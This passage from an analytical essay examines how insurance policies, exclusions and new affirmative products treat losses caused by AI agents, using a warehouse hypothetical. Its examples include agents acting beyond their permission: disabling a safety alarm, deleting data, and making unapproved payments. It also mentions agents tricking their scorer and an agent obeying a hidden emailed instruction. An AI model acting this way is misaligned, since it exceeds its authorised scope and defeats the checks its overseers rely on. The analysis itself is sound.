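Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use "silent-AI exposure" for AI losses that may fall under policies not clearly written with AI in mind. They point out that this exposure is harder to analyse than silent cyber, where the question is usually whether a cyber event is part of some other loss. A court may also have to decide whether the AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was a product that failed, or was only part of the background.

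Existing policies handle AI most easily when a person uses it as a tool. The criminals who used deepfake video to defraud Arup meant to steal, just as they would have with a forged letter, and crime policies already have wording for that. When the AI is a product that failed, a claim for financial loss is usually made against its developer and falls under the developer's errors and omissions (E&O) policy. The PocketOS deletion is much harder to fit into existing policies, because the agent caused the loss and no person wanted it.

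Background cases are easy to mistake for AI losses. Suppose the refrigeration agent had left the alarm on, but it failed because of a dead battery. The agent would still have been running the plant when the stock spoiled, but it would have made no more difference to the loss than the war made to the ships' bad navigation. In the original example, the agent switched the alarm off, so its decision contributed to the loss, although a fault in the plant did the damage.

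The comparison with cyber is weakest on intent. In all the main cases, someone attacked on purpose and the insured was plainly a victim. No insurer argued that Merck or EMOI had expected or intended the malware. A deployer chooses its agent, gives it a goal and may read its logs, so an insurer can dispute the deployer's own state of mind. The losses in lesser-known accident cases, such as the crashed database in *Ward*, are closer to most losses an agent might cause, but the courts decided those cases on the meaning of "physical" and said little about intent.

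A deployer can still use *Merck* to resist an exclusion. If an insurer tries to extend the words "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured" to the aims of software, the deployer can answer that insurers had years to add AI to the clause. But the deployer can't use that argument where it has the burden of proof. A business that must show a "malicious" act or theft by an "employee" will be at a disadvantage under the old wording, as Sony and EMOI were.

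*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers are repeating the mistake they made with cyber, because most of the risk from AI agents sits unpriced in existing cyber, professional and general liability policies. In one survey it cites, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The corresponding author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, and the surveys measure opinions rather than losses. There is not yet an AI equivalent of PCS's $3 billion loss estimate for NotPetya.

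They want the PRA and Lloyd's to encourage or direct insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date. That would reduce the number of disputes, but judging by the cyber deadlines, many insurers would comply by excluding AI. This could leave the warehouse worse off than it is now. In a state whose courts look at the result, its present CGL policy probably covers the visitor's injury because no clause mentions AI.

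## Exclusions that remove AI losses whatever anyone intended

An insurer can change that result with a one-page endorsement. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts the standard US forms, introduced three optional endorsements that remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. To rely on one, an insurer must prove that the system meets the endorsement's definition of generative AI and that the harm arose out of it. The insurer doesn't have to prove what the warehouse's managers expected or what the agent was trying to do.

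Under the older wording, cover could depend on whether the agent had misread an instruction, obeyed an attacker or planned to spoil the stock. Under the broadest new form, the warehouse probably has no cover for the visitor's injury in any of these cases. It is less clear whether the form excludes an injury caused by a coding error, because the fault may lie in ordinary software that connects the agent to the controls.

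The forms also apply equally to careful and careless businesses. A warehouse operator that tested its agent for months and told it in writing not to touch the alarm loses the same cover as one that did neither.

### The ISO and Berkley wordings

The broadest ISO exclusion, CG 40 47, applies to both main parts of the CGL policy: Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for listed wrongs such as libel. CG 40 48 applies only to Coverage B. CG 35 08 (ISO's *Exclusion*, 2025) applies to a separate coverage part for products and completed operations, which covers injuries that a business's goods or finished work cause away from its premises.

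The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion, PC 51380, which it calls "absolute". It is for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which protect people who run staff benefit plans. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers for policyholders, quotes the exclusion's opening words, which exclude any claim "arising out of, or attributable to" the building or use of AI, whether proved or only alleged.

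| Form | Policy it changes | Effect on claims about the warehouse agent |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL, Coverages A and B | Probably no cover for the visitor's injury |
| CG 40 48 | CGL, Coverage B only | The visitor's injury stays covered; a libel written by an agent does not |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | No effect on the warehouse; may remove cover for the firm that supplied or installed the agent |
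| PC 51380 | D&O, E&O, fiduciary | No cover if shareholders sue the directors for leaving the agent unsupervised |

None of these forms changes the warehouse legal liability policy, so the claim for the spoiled stock is unaffected unless that insurer adds its own exclusion.

Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed a similar specimen absolute exclusion to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association in April. It applies to AI used "by any person or entity", so the AI need not belong to the insured. It expressly excludes claims over inadequate AI policies or training, breach of a duty to contain AI, and promises made by a chatbot. The last of these would exclude a claim like the one Air Canada lost. Another item would remove cover for a company's directors if shareholders sued them for failing to spot a deepfake, even if the only AI involved belonged to the fraudsters.

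### Who has filed, and what regulators approved

US insurers generally have to file new policy forms with state regulators. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no generative AI exclusions on file in mid-2025 but 4,078 state-level records of them by 31 July 2026, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). Of those records, 2,369 (58%) were in force. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed an ISO form or an equivalent by April 2026, according to Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

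That headline claims more than the figures support, because they are counts of filings, not policies. An insurer may file a form to have it ready, then add it only to the policies of customers it considers risky. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from an association of insurance agents, calls such forms a "back-pocket tool". Nobody has published a count of the businesses whose policies contain one.

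Reported approval rates differ widely because they measure different things. Regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to figures from The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews, which analyses filings across the market, found that regulators approved over 41% and rejected under 1% in the period to 21 April. Most of the rest were presumably still pending.

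In the few rejections, according to Big “I”, regulators objected to overly broad exclusions, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, wording that removed the duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a business has used up the limit of its main liability policy. A business can easily miss this gap in its coverage if its main policy has no AI exclusion. Suppose the warehouse has a $1 million CGL policy without an AI exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. If the visitor wins $3 million, the CGL insurer pays the first $1 million and the warehouse may have to pay the other $2 million itself.

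### Whether an agent that acts is "generative"

ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is not exhaustive. Verisk, ISO's parent, based the definition on government sources and on definitions from the national association of state insurance regulators, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

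The warehouse could argue that an exclusion for "generative" AI concerns what a system creates, such as a false statement or a faulty drawing, whereas the visitor was hurt by something the agent did. This argument is weak if the agent runs on a large language model. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it doesn't matter that the agent caused this harm by sending a command. In any case, the agent wrote a log entry about the alarm, and an insurer could describe its command as code.

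The argument is much better if the warehouse instead uses a controller that was trained on years of plant data and produces only settings for the compressors and the alarm. The insurer would call each setting a "response". The warehouse would answer that if every output is a response, every machine-learning system is generative and the word "generative" has no purpose. Courts often read a general word in light of the examples beside it, and a setting of minus 20 degrees has little in common with text or video.

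*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates insurers' concern with the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective items before anyone noticed. But a system that only sorts items into "pass" and "fail" may fall outside ISO's definition for the same reason as the controller. An insurer that attached CG 40 47 to avoid this loss might still have to pay.

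Berkley's definition, set out in Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, avoids the problem by including systems that infer how to produce predictions, recommendations or "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". That plainly includes the controller and the vision system. The wording closely follows the EU's AI Act but omits the Act's references to autonomy and to adapting after deployment, so it could also include quite simple predictive software.

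Neither definition mentions agents. People from Insuraviews said that some insurers' own definitions name autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators, but Big “I” quotes only ISO's definition in its account. For an agent built on a language model, naming agents would mostly spare the insurer from having to argue that the exclusion applies. It would matter more for the controller, if a court accepted that something with such a narrow job was an agent.

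### How far "arising out of" reaches

US courts usually read "arising out of" broadly. Many require only that the harm would not have happened without the excluded thing, or that the two had some real connection. Both tests are much looser than requiring the excluded thing to be the main cause. Some courts read the phrase more narrowly in an exclusion than in a promise of cover. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert, warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor.

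The disabled alarm is an easy case for the insurer because, without the agent's decision, the alarm would have warned the staff, who would probably have prevented the injury.

Suppose instead that the agent never touched the alarm, but a maintenance manager had asked a chatbot to draft the plant's inspection schedule. The draft left out one valve, the manager didn't notice, and the valve leaked. On a broad reading, the resulting injury also arises out of generative AI. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage similarly told Insurance Business that a builder's use of AI for even a single estimate or design decision could trigger the exclusion if it contributed to a later claim.

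These exclusions must have a limit. If a chatbot wrote the invitation that brought the visitor to the warehouse, the injury would not have happened without generative AI, but almost any court would call that a coincidence. The inspection schedule is a harder case because the AI's mistake led to the leak, but a person was responsible for checking the schedule.

The ISO wording may help policyholders because it refers only to AI itself, whereas Berkley's exclusion refers to the "use, deployment, or development" of AI. A policyholder could argue that injuries arise out of what people do with a thing, and that the ISO form never explains which uses count or whose. Insuraviews noted that the definitions in the filings do not distinguish a business's own AI tools from services that other companies provide. The warehouse might therefore lose cover because its refrigeration contractor used an AI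 diagnostic program that the warehouse knew nothing about. An insurer would reply that the wording is broad but not ambiguous.

### When a person was careless too

The visitor alleges that the warehouse supervised its agent badly. That is human negligence, but it injured the visitor only through what the agent did. The New York Court of Appeals decided a similar case in 1996, in which a tenant who had been attacked sued a landlord for poor security. The landlord's policy excluded claims based on assault, and the court held that the exclusion applied because the tenant would have had no claim without the assault. By the same reasoning, the exclusion in CG 40 47 would apply to the visitor's claim of poor supervision.

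The warehouse's one good answer is to argue that ISO knew how to exclude negligent supervision and chose not to do so in the AI exclusion. The new exclusions for assault and human trafficking, which ISO filed at the same time, expressly extend to negligent hiring, training, supervision and monitoring (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The AI exclusion contains no such list.

The insurer can reply that the assault form lists negligent supervision only to remove doubt, and that the list concerns supervision "of a person", which would make little sense for software. That reply is probably enough in New York, but in states whose courts read exclusions narrowly, the omission gives the warehouse an argument for coverage. The warehouse could not make that argument under the London specimen, which lists inadequate procedures and training.

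An AI exclusion may not apply if carelessness unrelated to AI also caused the loss. In a 1973 California case, a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it fired too easily. While he was hunting from his car, the car hit a bump and the gun went off, paralysing a passenger. His home insurance policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the California Supreme Court held that the policy covered the claim, because filing the trigger was negligent whether or not he was driving.

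Suppose the visitor also proves that the leak happened because the warehouse had skipped two years of compressor servicing. Poor servicing is negligent whether or not an AI agent runs the plant, so the warehouse should keep its cover in California. Its claim would be weaker in New York, where the insurer would argue that the alarm would have prevented the injury if the agent had left it on. English law is worse still for the warehouse, because if the agent's decision and the poor servicing were both direct causes, the express exclusion of one would defeat the claim, as in *KR*.

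The duty to defend also helps the warehouse. A complaint that alleges both poor servicing and poor supervision of the agent is a mixed claim, so a California insurer would generally have to defend all of it. The visitor's lawyer may not know that an AI agent was involved. If the complaint alleges only that an alarm was off, nothing in it triggers the exclusion, and courts differ on when an insurer may use other facts to refuse a defence. Claimants who want an insurer to pay will soon learn to leave AI out of their complaints where they honestly can.

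*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, calls this "classification risk", because cover can depend on how a claimant describes the case. An exclusion based on technology should reduce that risk, but only if everyone agrees that the technology caused the loss.

### The policyholder's other arguments

No court ruling on the scope of an AI exclusion had become public by early December 2026. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that there was no bellwether case yet. She expects the first disputes to be over E&O and D&O policies, because many AI lawsuits concern what companies told their shareholders. Until a court rules, insurers and policyholders have to argue from older exclusions.

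Jones Day, which advises policyholders, relies on the rules that insurers must write exclusions clearly and that courts read them narrowly. The most encouraging precedent for policyholders concerns the pollution exclusion, which, read literally, removes cover for harm from almost any irritating or toxic substance. In 2003 the California Supreme Court limited it to what people ordinarily think of as pollution, so a landlord kept his cover after wasp pesticide allegedly killed a tenant. A court might similarly limit the AI exclusion to harms that people associate with generative AI.

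Insurers can point out that other states apply the pollution exclusion as written. The ordinary harms of generative AI are also much harder to identify, since the technology is new and people use it for nearly everything. Even a narrow reading may not help the warehouse, because an AI agent that ignores its limits is one of the dangers people talk about most.

Policyholders may also argue that the exclusion makes their cover illusory. Some courts will not enforce an exclusion that takes away all, or nearly all, of what the insurer promised. For most businesses this argument should fail, because the policy still covers ordinary accidents, such as a visitor slipping on ice in the warehouse car park. The argument gets stronger as a business hands more of its work to AI. A firm whose agents run its plant, schedule its staff and direct its vehicles might struggle to name a serious accident that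 did not involve AI. Its insurer would answer that the firm chose to work that way and could have bought a different policy.

Crawford (2026) argues in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that the new exclusions are a "strong indicator" that insurers think existing policies cover AI liabilities. Insurers reply that they are only clarifying their original intention. PropertyCasualty360 offers support for both sides, describing the exposure as "not contemplated" under the standard CGL form but adding that attaching the exclusion will generally reduce cover, because nothing excluded the risk before.

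The second statement is more persuasive, because a CGL policy covers even the kinds of accident nobody contemplated, unless an exclusion applies. But Crawford's argument helps only a business whose policy lacks the new form, so the important date for the warehouse is its last renewal. In many states an insurer must send a notice when it reduces cover at renewal, and the warehouse should check whether it received one.

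### Whether insurers should exclude AI

Insurers set premiums for these policies before agents were common, and an unpriced risk can grow quickly. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A business that uses AI for one task could then lose cover for everything else. Darryl Smith, a partner at Clyde & Co, says in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the forms help insurers define, price and manage the risk.

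The exclusions offer less certainty than that suggests. They settle the easy cases, such as the language-model agent that switches off an alarm, but they replace arguments about intent with arguments about what counts as generative AI and which losses arise out of it. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle has a commercial interest, since Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, but the disputes above suggest that he is right.

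The AI exclusions also leave businesses with less replacement cover than the cyber exclusions did. When ISO removed cyber losses from the CGL form, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Insurance Business reports that no "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer on forms filed with the regulator) fills the gap for AI, although some specialist insurers sell policies outside that system. A business can hold five policies and have no cover for AI losses under any of them if each insurer excludes AI from its own line.

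An insurer that excludes AI losses learns less about them. It may keep a file on each claim it refuses, but it will seldom find out what the injury finally cost or which safeguards would have prevented it. It then has no claims record to help it price the risk, which it excluded because it could not set a price. Trout and colleagues would dispute part of this, because they expect AI to change too fast for past claims to predict future ones. But insurers could still learn from old claims how agents fail and how much courts award.

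They call the exclusions "perhaps necessary" but say they widen the coverage gap. They propose that insurers exclude only accumulation risks that nobody can yet insure, such as the failure of a model provider on which thousands of businesses depend. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Excluding this kind of risk is sensible because one faulty model could produce claims under a large share of an insurer's policies on the same day, whereas an injury in one warehouse would not.

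The two are hard to tell apart afterwards. If the refrigeration agent disabled the alarm because of a tendency in the underlying model, the insurer could attribute the injury to a provider's failure, even if no other customer had suffered a loss. The exclusion would work better if it applied only when the same fault had caused losses at many businesses within a set period.

No 2027 edition of the ISO forms had become public by early December 2026, but Insuraviews expects insurers to divide their AI exclusions into two kinds over 2026 and 2027. Some would exclude every AI loss, while others would restore cover for AI that was auditable and that the business had disclosed. Under the second kind, the warehouse that told its insurer about the agent and kept its logs would again be better off than the one that did neither.

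## Policies written to cover AI failures

A business whose policies exclude AI can buy some of that cover back. A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI failures. Most of the sellers are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies funded by other insurers. Their product pages and announcements are public, but the policies generally aren't, as Leung and colleagues point out, and a product page doesn't bind an insurer the way a policy does.

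The products differ most in what makes them pay, and this largely decides whether anyone's intent matters.

### Cover for missed targets

The reinsurer Munich Re sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now calls the cover aiSure. Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, sells a version to AI developers, and its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, explained the trigger in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. From failure to payment, it works roughly like this:

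1. A developer guarantees its customer a level of performance, such as catching 98% of fraudulent payments.
2. The insurer compares the system's past predictions with what actually happened, to see whether the guarantee is realistic, and writes the threshold into the policy.
3. During the policy period, the same comparison shows whether the system is meeting the threshold.
4. If it isn't, the developer owes its customer the compensation it promised, and the insurer reimburses the developer.

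Suppose a developer guarantees that its system will catch 98% of fraudulent payments, and 10,000 such payments of $500 each pass through it in a year. The guarantee allows the system to miss 200. If it misses 300 and the guarantee covers the excess, the developer owes $50,000. The insurer doesn't need to know why the system fell short, and Munich Re advertises that its cover requires "no legal liability element". Intent would matter only if the developer let the system deteriorate on purpose, since the general rule against insuring one's own wilful acts still applies.

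Munich Re's *aiSure™* also describes cover for a deployer's own losses from AI errors, and separate cover for lawsuits. Mosaic's version is meant to complement other insurance, leaving outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to cyber and technology E&O policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

A performance guarantee suits a system that makes many similar predictions, but it is a poor fit for the warehouse. Suppose the agent's developer had guaranteed a 15% cut in the energy bill. The agent switched off the alarm and met the target, so the insurer would owe nothing for the spoiled stock. A guarantee that the rooms stay cold for 99% of the year wouldn't help either. If the rooms were warm for a 48-hour weekend, everything in the building would be ruined, but 48 hours is only about 0.5% of the year, so the insurer would still owe nothing. A 99.9%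 guarantee would allow fewer than nine warm hours, so the insurer would pay.

The agent must also be unable to influence the measurement. Bertram's examples include a property valuation checked against the final sale price, which the valuation system does not control. The agents in the July incident were trying to trick their scorer, so a guarantee based on that score would have been worth very little.

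### Cover for claims

Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo sell liability policies for AI failures. Suppose the warehouse had bought Armilla's policy before its customers sued over the stock. The warehouse would report the claim, and the insurer would check whether it arose from a failure listed in the policy. If it did, and no exclusion applied, the insurer would pay for the defence and then any settlement or judgment, minus the retention and up to the limit.

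Armilla lists claims arising from "incorrect decisions, improper tool use, or escalation errors". If the policy follows that description, the agent's decision brings the claim within the cover, and the warehouse doesn't have to show that the decision was an accident. An insurer might still argue that switching off the alarm was not an "incorrect" decision, because it saved energy as the warehouse had asked. "Improper tool use" fits better, and so does "escalation errors", because the agent didn't ask anyone first.

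Armilla describes its property damage cover in different ways, so the policy wording matters. One description refers to damage to other people's property caused by "generative AI and AI agents". Another, on Armilla's product page, refers to damage caused by "underperforming" AI. The customers' claim easily fits the first description but may not fit the second, because an agent that beat its energy target was arguably not underperforming. For the visitor's claim, the warehouse would also have to check whether the policy covers bodily injury.

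Liability policies normally exclude the insured's own deliberate wrongdoing, and a buyer should expect policies written for AI failures to do the same. Applying that exclusion would again require deciding whose state of mind counts, but only among the people at the warehouse, provided the policy doesn't define the agent as an insured.

An attacker's intent may matter less under an AI policy than under a cyber policy. Leung and colleagues observe that some AI insurers' marketing describes attacks on AI systems as model errors or agent failures, whereas cyber cover depends on unauthorised access. If the AI policies match the marketing, a business whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction in an email could claim without proving that anyone had broken in. Leung and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and think cyber insurers will probably remain the first to pay for such attacks.

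### Cover for a list of events

On 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will start selling a policy that covers a business's own losses and claims by others after an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), this includes cases where an AI tool "exceeds its authorized scope, acts without required approval" or fails to operate within established controls. Unsafe outputs, manipulation by an attacker and unstable behaviour also count.

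A claim can succeed only if the event is an AI Incident and the loss is of a kind the policy covers. For the visitor, the relevant kind is bodily injury resulting from "reliance on AI output or an autonomous digital action". Switching off an alarm through software is an autonomous digital action, and the injury resulted partly from it, although the plant fault came between the two.

Several of the listed events depend on what the agent was allowed to do, but none depends on what it was trying to do. Nobody had told the warehouse agent anything about the alarm. The warehouse would argue that permission to adjust temperatures did not include permission to disable safety equipment, and that the alarm was itself an established control. The agent's written instructions would be the main evidence, as they would be under a cyber policy that covers unauthorised use.

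A business's answers in its insurance application could also matter. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell will look at what a business allows its AI tools to do and how it supervises and restricts them. A business that says its agent can't touch safety systems helps define the agent's scope, but if the answer is wrong, it also gives the insurer a misrepresentation defence.

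Cowbell's new policy would fill a gap in crime insurance. In one of Cowbell's examples, an accounts agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders, and a supplier then goes into liquidation. The wholesaler whose agent sent $400,000 of tax money to a failing supplier has much the same loss. Crime cover would not pay because nobody stole anything, but Cowbell's policy covers funds that the business can't recover after an "unapproved" action.

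Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, so its form doesn't need state approval. If a non-admitted insurer fails, its customers generally can't collect from the state funds that pay claims when a licensed insurer fails.

Other insurers have added AI wording to their existing policies. AXA XL added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024, and Coalition has included AI cover in its cyber policy since 2025. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reported a similar addition to CFC's intellectual property policy in September.

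An added clause of this kind usually extends the list of events that trigger a policy, but the policy's other terms still apply. If a cyber policy covers lost income only after a malicious act, confirming that the act may involve AI does not help PocketOS, whose agent meant no harm. Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* promotes the AI wording in a different product, a cyber policy for larger companies. It promises a definition of how the policy covers AI losses but gives none, and all its examples, such as deepfakes and data poisoning, involve an attacker.

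Some policy additions cover only part of a loss. According to IAPP, Coalition's deepfake endorsement pays for forensic analysis, legal help with removing the deepfake, and crisis communications. It wouldn't have reimbursed the $25 million that an Arup employee sent to criminals. Recovering that money would still depend on the company's crime cover.

### Cover for autonomous machines

Apollo, an insurer at Lloyd's, covers autonomous systems through its ibott syndicate. Leung and colleagues report that in March 2026 ibott and the broker Marsh announced an insurance facility for Uber's driverless ride-hailing, but they don't give the policy wording on what triggers cover. In a typical motor claim, the car hits someone, who then claims against the operator, and the insurer pays if the operator is liable.

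Intent rarely causes trouble here, because motor insurers are used to deliberate manoeuvres that go wrong. If a driver swerves to avoid a dog and hits a parked van, the insurer treats the collision as an accident even though the swerve was deliberate. It would be natural to treat a driverless car the same way. The warehouse's driverless forklifts seem reasonable candidates for this kind of cover, but a refrigeration controller is less familiar to motor underwriters.

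Definitions of AI vary as well. Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, which launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026, define AI as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action", according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*. That definition covers the controller trained only on plant data, which may fall outside ISO's definition of generative AI. A business that buys AI cover to replace what an exclusion removed needs the new policy to define AI at least as broadly as the exclusion does, or neither policy will cover some losses.

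### ElevenLabs and the AIUC-1 tests

AIUC links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that companies that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for having airbags. The audit covers areas including data privacy, security and safety, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Testers try to make the agent fail, and auditors review the company's policies and controls. BSI, the British standards body, offers the policy and control review.

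In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents for customer support and sales, announced the first insurance policy backed by this certification. Its agents had been through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, modelled on real failures such as false answers and prompt injection. The announcement says the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness", but it doesn't say how many tests the agents failed. It also omits the policy's limit, trigger wording and exclusions. Its example of an insured risk is an agent giving a customer incorrect information, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

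ElevenLabs also says that companies can now insure its agents "just like any other employee". If a policy treated an agent as an employee, an exclusion for employees' deliberate acts could apply to the agent and reduce the buyer's cover.

A certificate is most informative about the version and setup that the testers examined. ElevenLabs supplies more than three million deployed agents, which its customers use for very different jobs. It says that building on its platform takes a customer up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished certification in four weeks. The rest presumably depends on what the customer has asked its agent to do and which systems the agent can reach, the same choices that led to the warehouse's problem.

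AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because companies that pass its audit are potential insurance customers. Losses on certified agents should give it a reason to audit strictly, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than the insurers behind it.

### Mapping the cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 products, standard lines of insurance and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. In 969 of the 1,430 combinations, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there was too little evidence of a position. They classed the other 461 as affirmative (52.7%), silent (27.5%) or excluded (19.7%).

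The paper calls the affirmative share an upper bound because it measures what insurers advertise. Three people coded every combination, and they counted cover as affirmative if a product page named the threat or used a phrase broad enough to include it, such as "AI Agent Failure". Substantially fewer combinations would have counted if they had required actual policy wording. A broad phrase can count as cover for many threats. For example, the paper describes AIUC's materials as covering hallucination, infringement of intellectual property and data leakage, but counts its policy as affirmative for 44 of the 55 threats.

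Leung and colleagues' cautious treatment of exclusions also raises the affirmative share. They counted the ISO endorsements as excluding only three threats, though they acknowledged that a broad reading would exclude many more. If they had counted 39, as they did for Berkley's absolute exclusion, the share would have fallen to about 49%.

The appendix has a row for "rogue agents", a category taken from a list by the security project OWASP:

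| Public position | Products |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Coalition's cyber cover, Apollo's ibott |
| Silent | Technology E&O, D&O |
| Excluded | Two Berkley exclusions, and exclusions in E&O policies for design professionals such as architects |
| None | The other 16, including aiSure, standard cyber policies and the ISO endorsements |

The map doesn't show which kinds of loss each product pays for, so it is less encouraging for a deployer than it looks. Coalition's entry is affirmative, but cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, so its policy probably wouldn't cover the visitor's claim. The map lists no position on rogue agents for the ISO endorsements, although CG 40 47 would probably remove the warehouse's cover for the same injury. The warehouse event might also belong in a different row, "tool misuse / excessive agency", which has seven affirmative entries.

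The map also gives every threat equal weight. In a follow-up study, Leung and colleagues checked it against 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the records contained no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. A slow decline in accuracy is easier to miss in public records than a theft, so drift is probably undercounted. Still, insurers seem more willing to cover what they can measure than what happens most often.

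### How much the policies pay

AIUC's $50 million limit is the highest that Leung and colleagues list. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* had reported the same figure a year earlier. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and Mosaic offers up to €15 million. Any of these limits would be ample for a visitor's $3 million claim.

A large company could need far more cover than AIUC's limit. Merck had $1.75 billion of property cover when NotPetya struck, 35 times as much. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. S&P Global cites the case as evidence that AI claims can reach billions of dollars. The case concerned choices people made in building a model, and an AI liability insurer might well have refused to cover it, but it is still a fair guide to what a claim by a large group can cost.

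Large companies usually get high coverage limits by stacking policies in a tower, where each policy pays after the one beneath it is used up. Trout and colleagues think towers worth billions of dollars are achievable for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards and wording. AIUC employs the corresponding author and would profit from such a market. Many of the AI exclusions filed so far apply to the umbrella and excess policies that would form a tower's upper layers.

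### A clause for the warehouse

Trout and colleagues also want bodies such as ISO and the Lloyd's Market Association to publish model definitions and triggers for AI cover. For the warehouse, an insurer could add terms like these to both the CGL policy and the warehouse legal liability policy:

1. If an AI agent that you use helps to cause injury or damage, we will treat that injury or damage as an accident. This applies even if the agent acted deliberately, was pursuing a goal you gave it, or went beyond its instructions.
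2. The agent is not an insured or an employee. We will not treat what it aimed at, predicted or wrote as your intention or knowledge.
3. We will not pay if a director, or the manager in charge of the agent's work, wanted the injury or damage, or knew it was practically certain and could have prevented it. A test result or known failure rate does not prove this by itself.
4. "AI agent" means software that uses a trained model to choose its own steps and carries them out through other software or machines. It includes the software that connects it to them.
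5. No exclusion for AI applies to injury or damage covered by these terms.

Under these terms, the visitor's injury is an accident in California as well as in Kentucky. The warehouse can lose its cover because of the agent's log only if someone senior read the log and understood what would follow. The policy covers both a misread instruction and a coding error that turned off the alarm, so the insurer has no reason to argue about which one happened.

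Putting the terms in the ordinary policies also avoids a dispute over which insurer should pay. Suppose an engineer testifies that the refrigerant leaked so suddenly that no alarm could have prevented the injury. If the warehouse had a separate AI policy, its two insurers could each say that the other should pay. With the terms in the ordinary policies, the same insurer pays whether or not the agent contributed.

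The insurer would probably object to how much carelessness the terms cover. Suppose a director learns that the alarm is off and leaves it off for three months to improve the quarter's figures. If the plant has a serious fault about once a year, the chance of at least one in those three months is about 22%. Leaving the alarm off is reckless, but harm is far from practically certain, so the insurer would have to pay. The insurer might ask for a condition that the warehouse restore any disabled safety control within a day of discovering that it is off. The parties could then disagree about when the warehouse discovered this if the only record was in a log nobody had read.

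The chatbot that left a valve out of the inspection schedule does not meet the definition of an AI agent, so an AI exclusion elsewhere in the policy could still remove cover for the resulting leak. The terms also don't cover the warehouse's own losses, such as a broken door or lost income, and they can't override California's bar on insuring wilful acts. They include no rule for counting accidents if the agent switches off alarms at six warehouses over the same weekend.

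## One occurrence or many when an agent repeats an error

An agent that makes a mistake once will often repeat it, because the same model handles similar situations under the same instructions. Even when the insurer and the insured agree that the harm was accidental, they may disagree about how many accidents there were. In a CGL policy, both questions depend on the meaning of "occurrence." The limit and the retention usually apply to each occurrence, so the count determines how many limits are available and how many retentions the insured must pay. As Insurance Journal points out, the count also affects how fast losses use up an aggregate limit (the most the insurer will pay in a policy period) and whether they reach the umbrella and excess policies above.

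### What the count is worth

Suppose the warehouse company has eight sites, each with 50 cold rooms, and every room holds a different customer's stock. One hot weekend, the refrigeration agent wrongly calculates that the stock will stay cold if it turns off the cooling while electricity is expensive. It turns off the cooling in all 400 rooms, and each customer loses $20,000. In another version, the stock spoils in only five rooms at each site, but those 40 customers lose $150,000 each.

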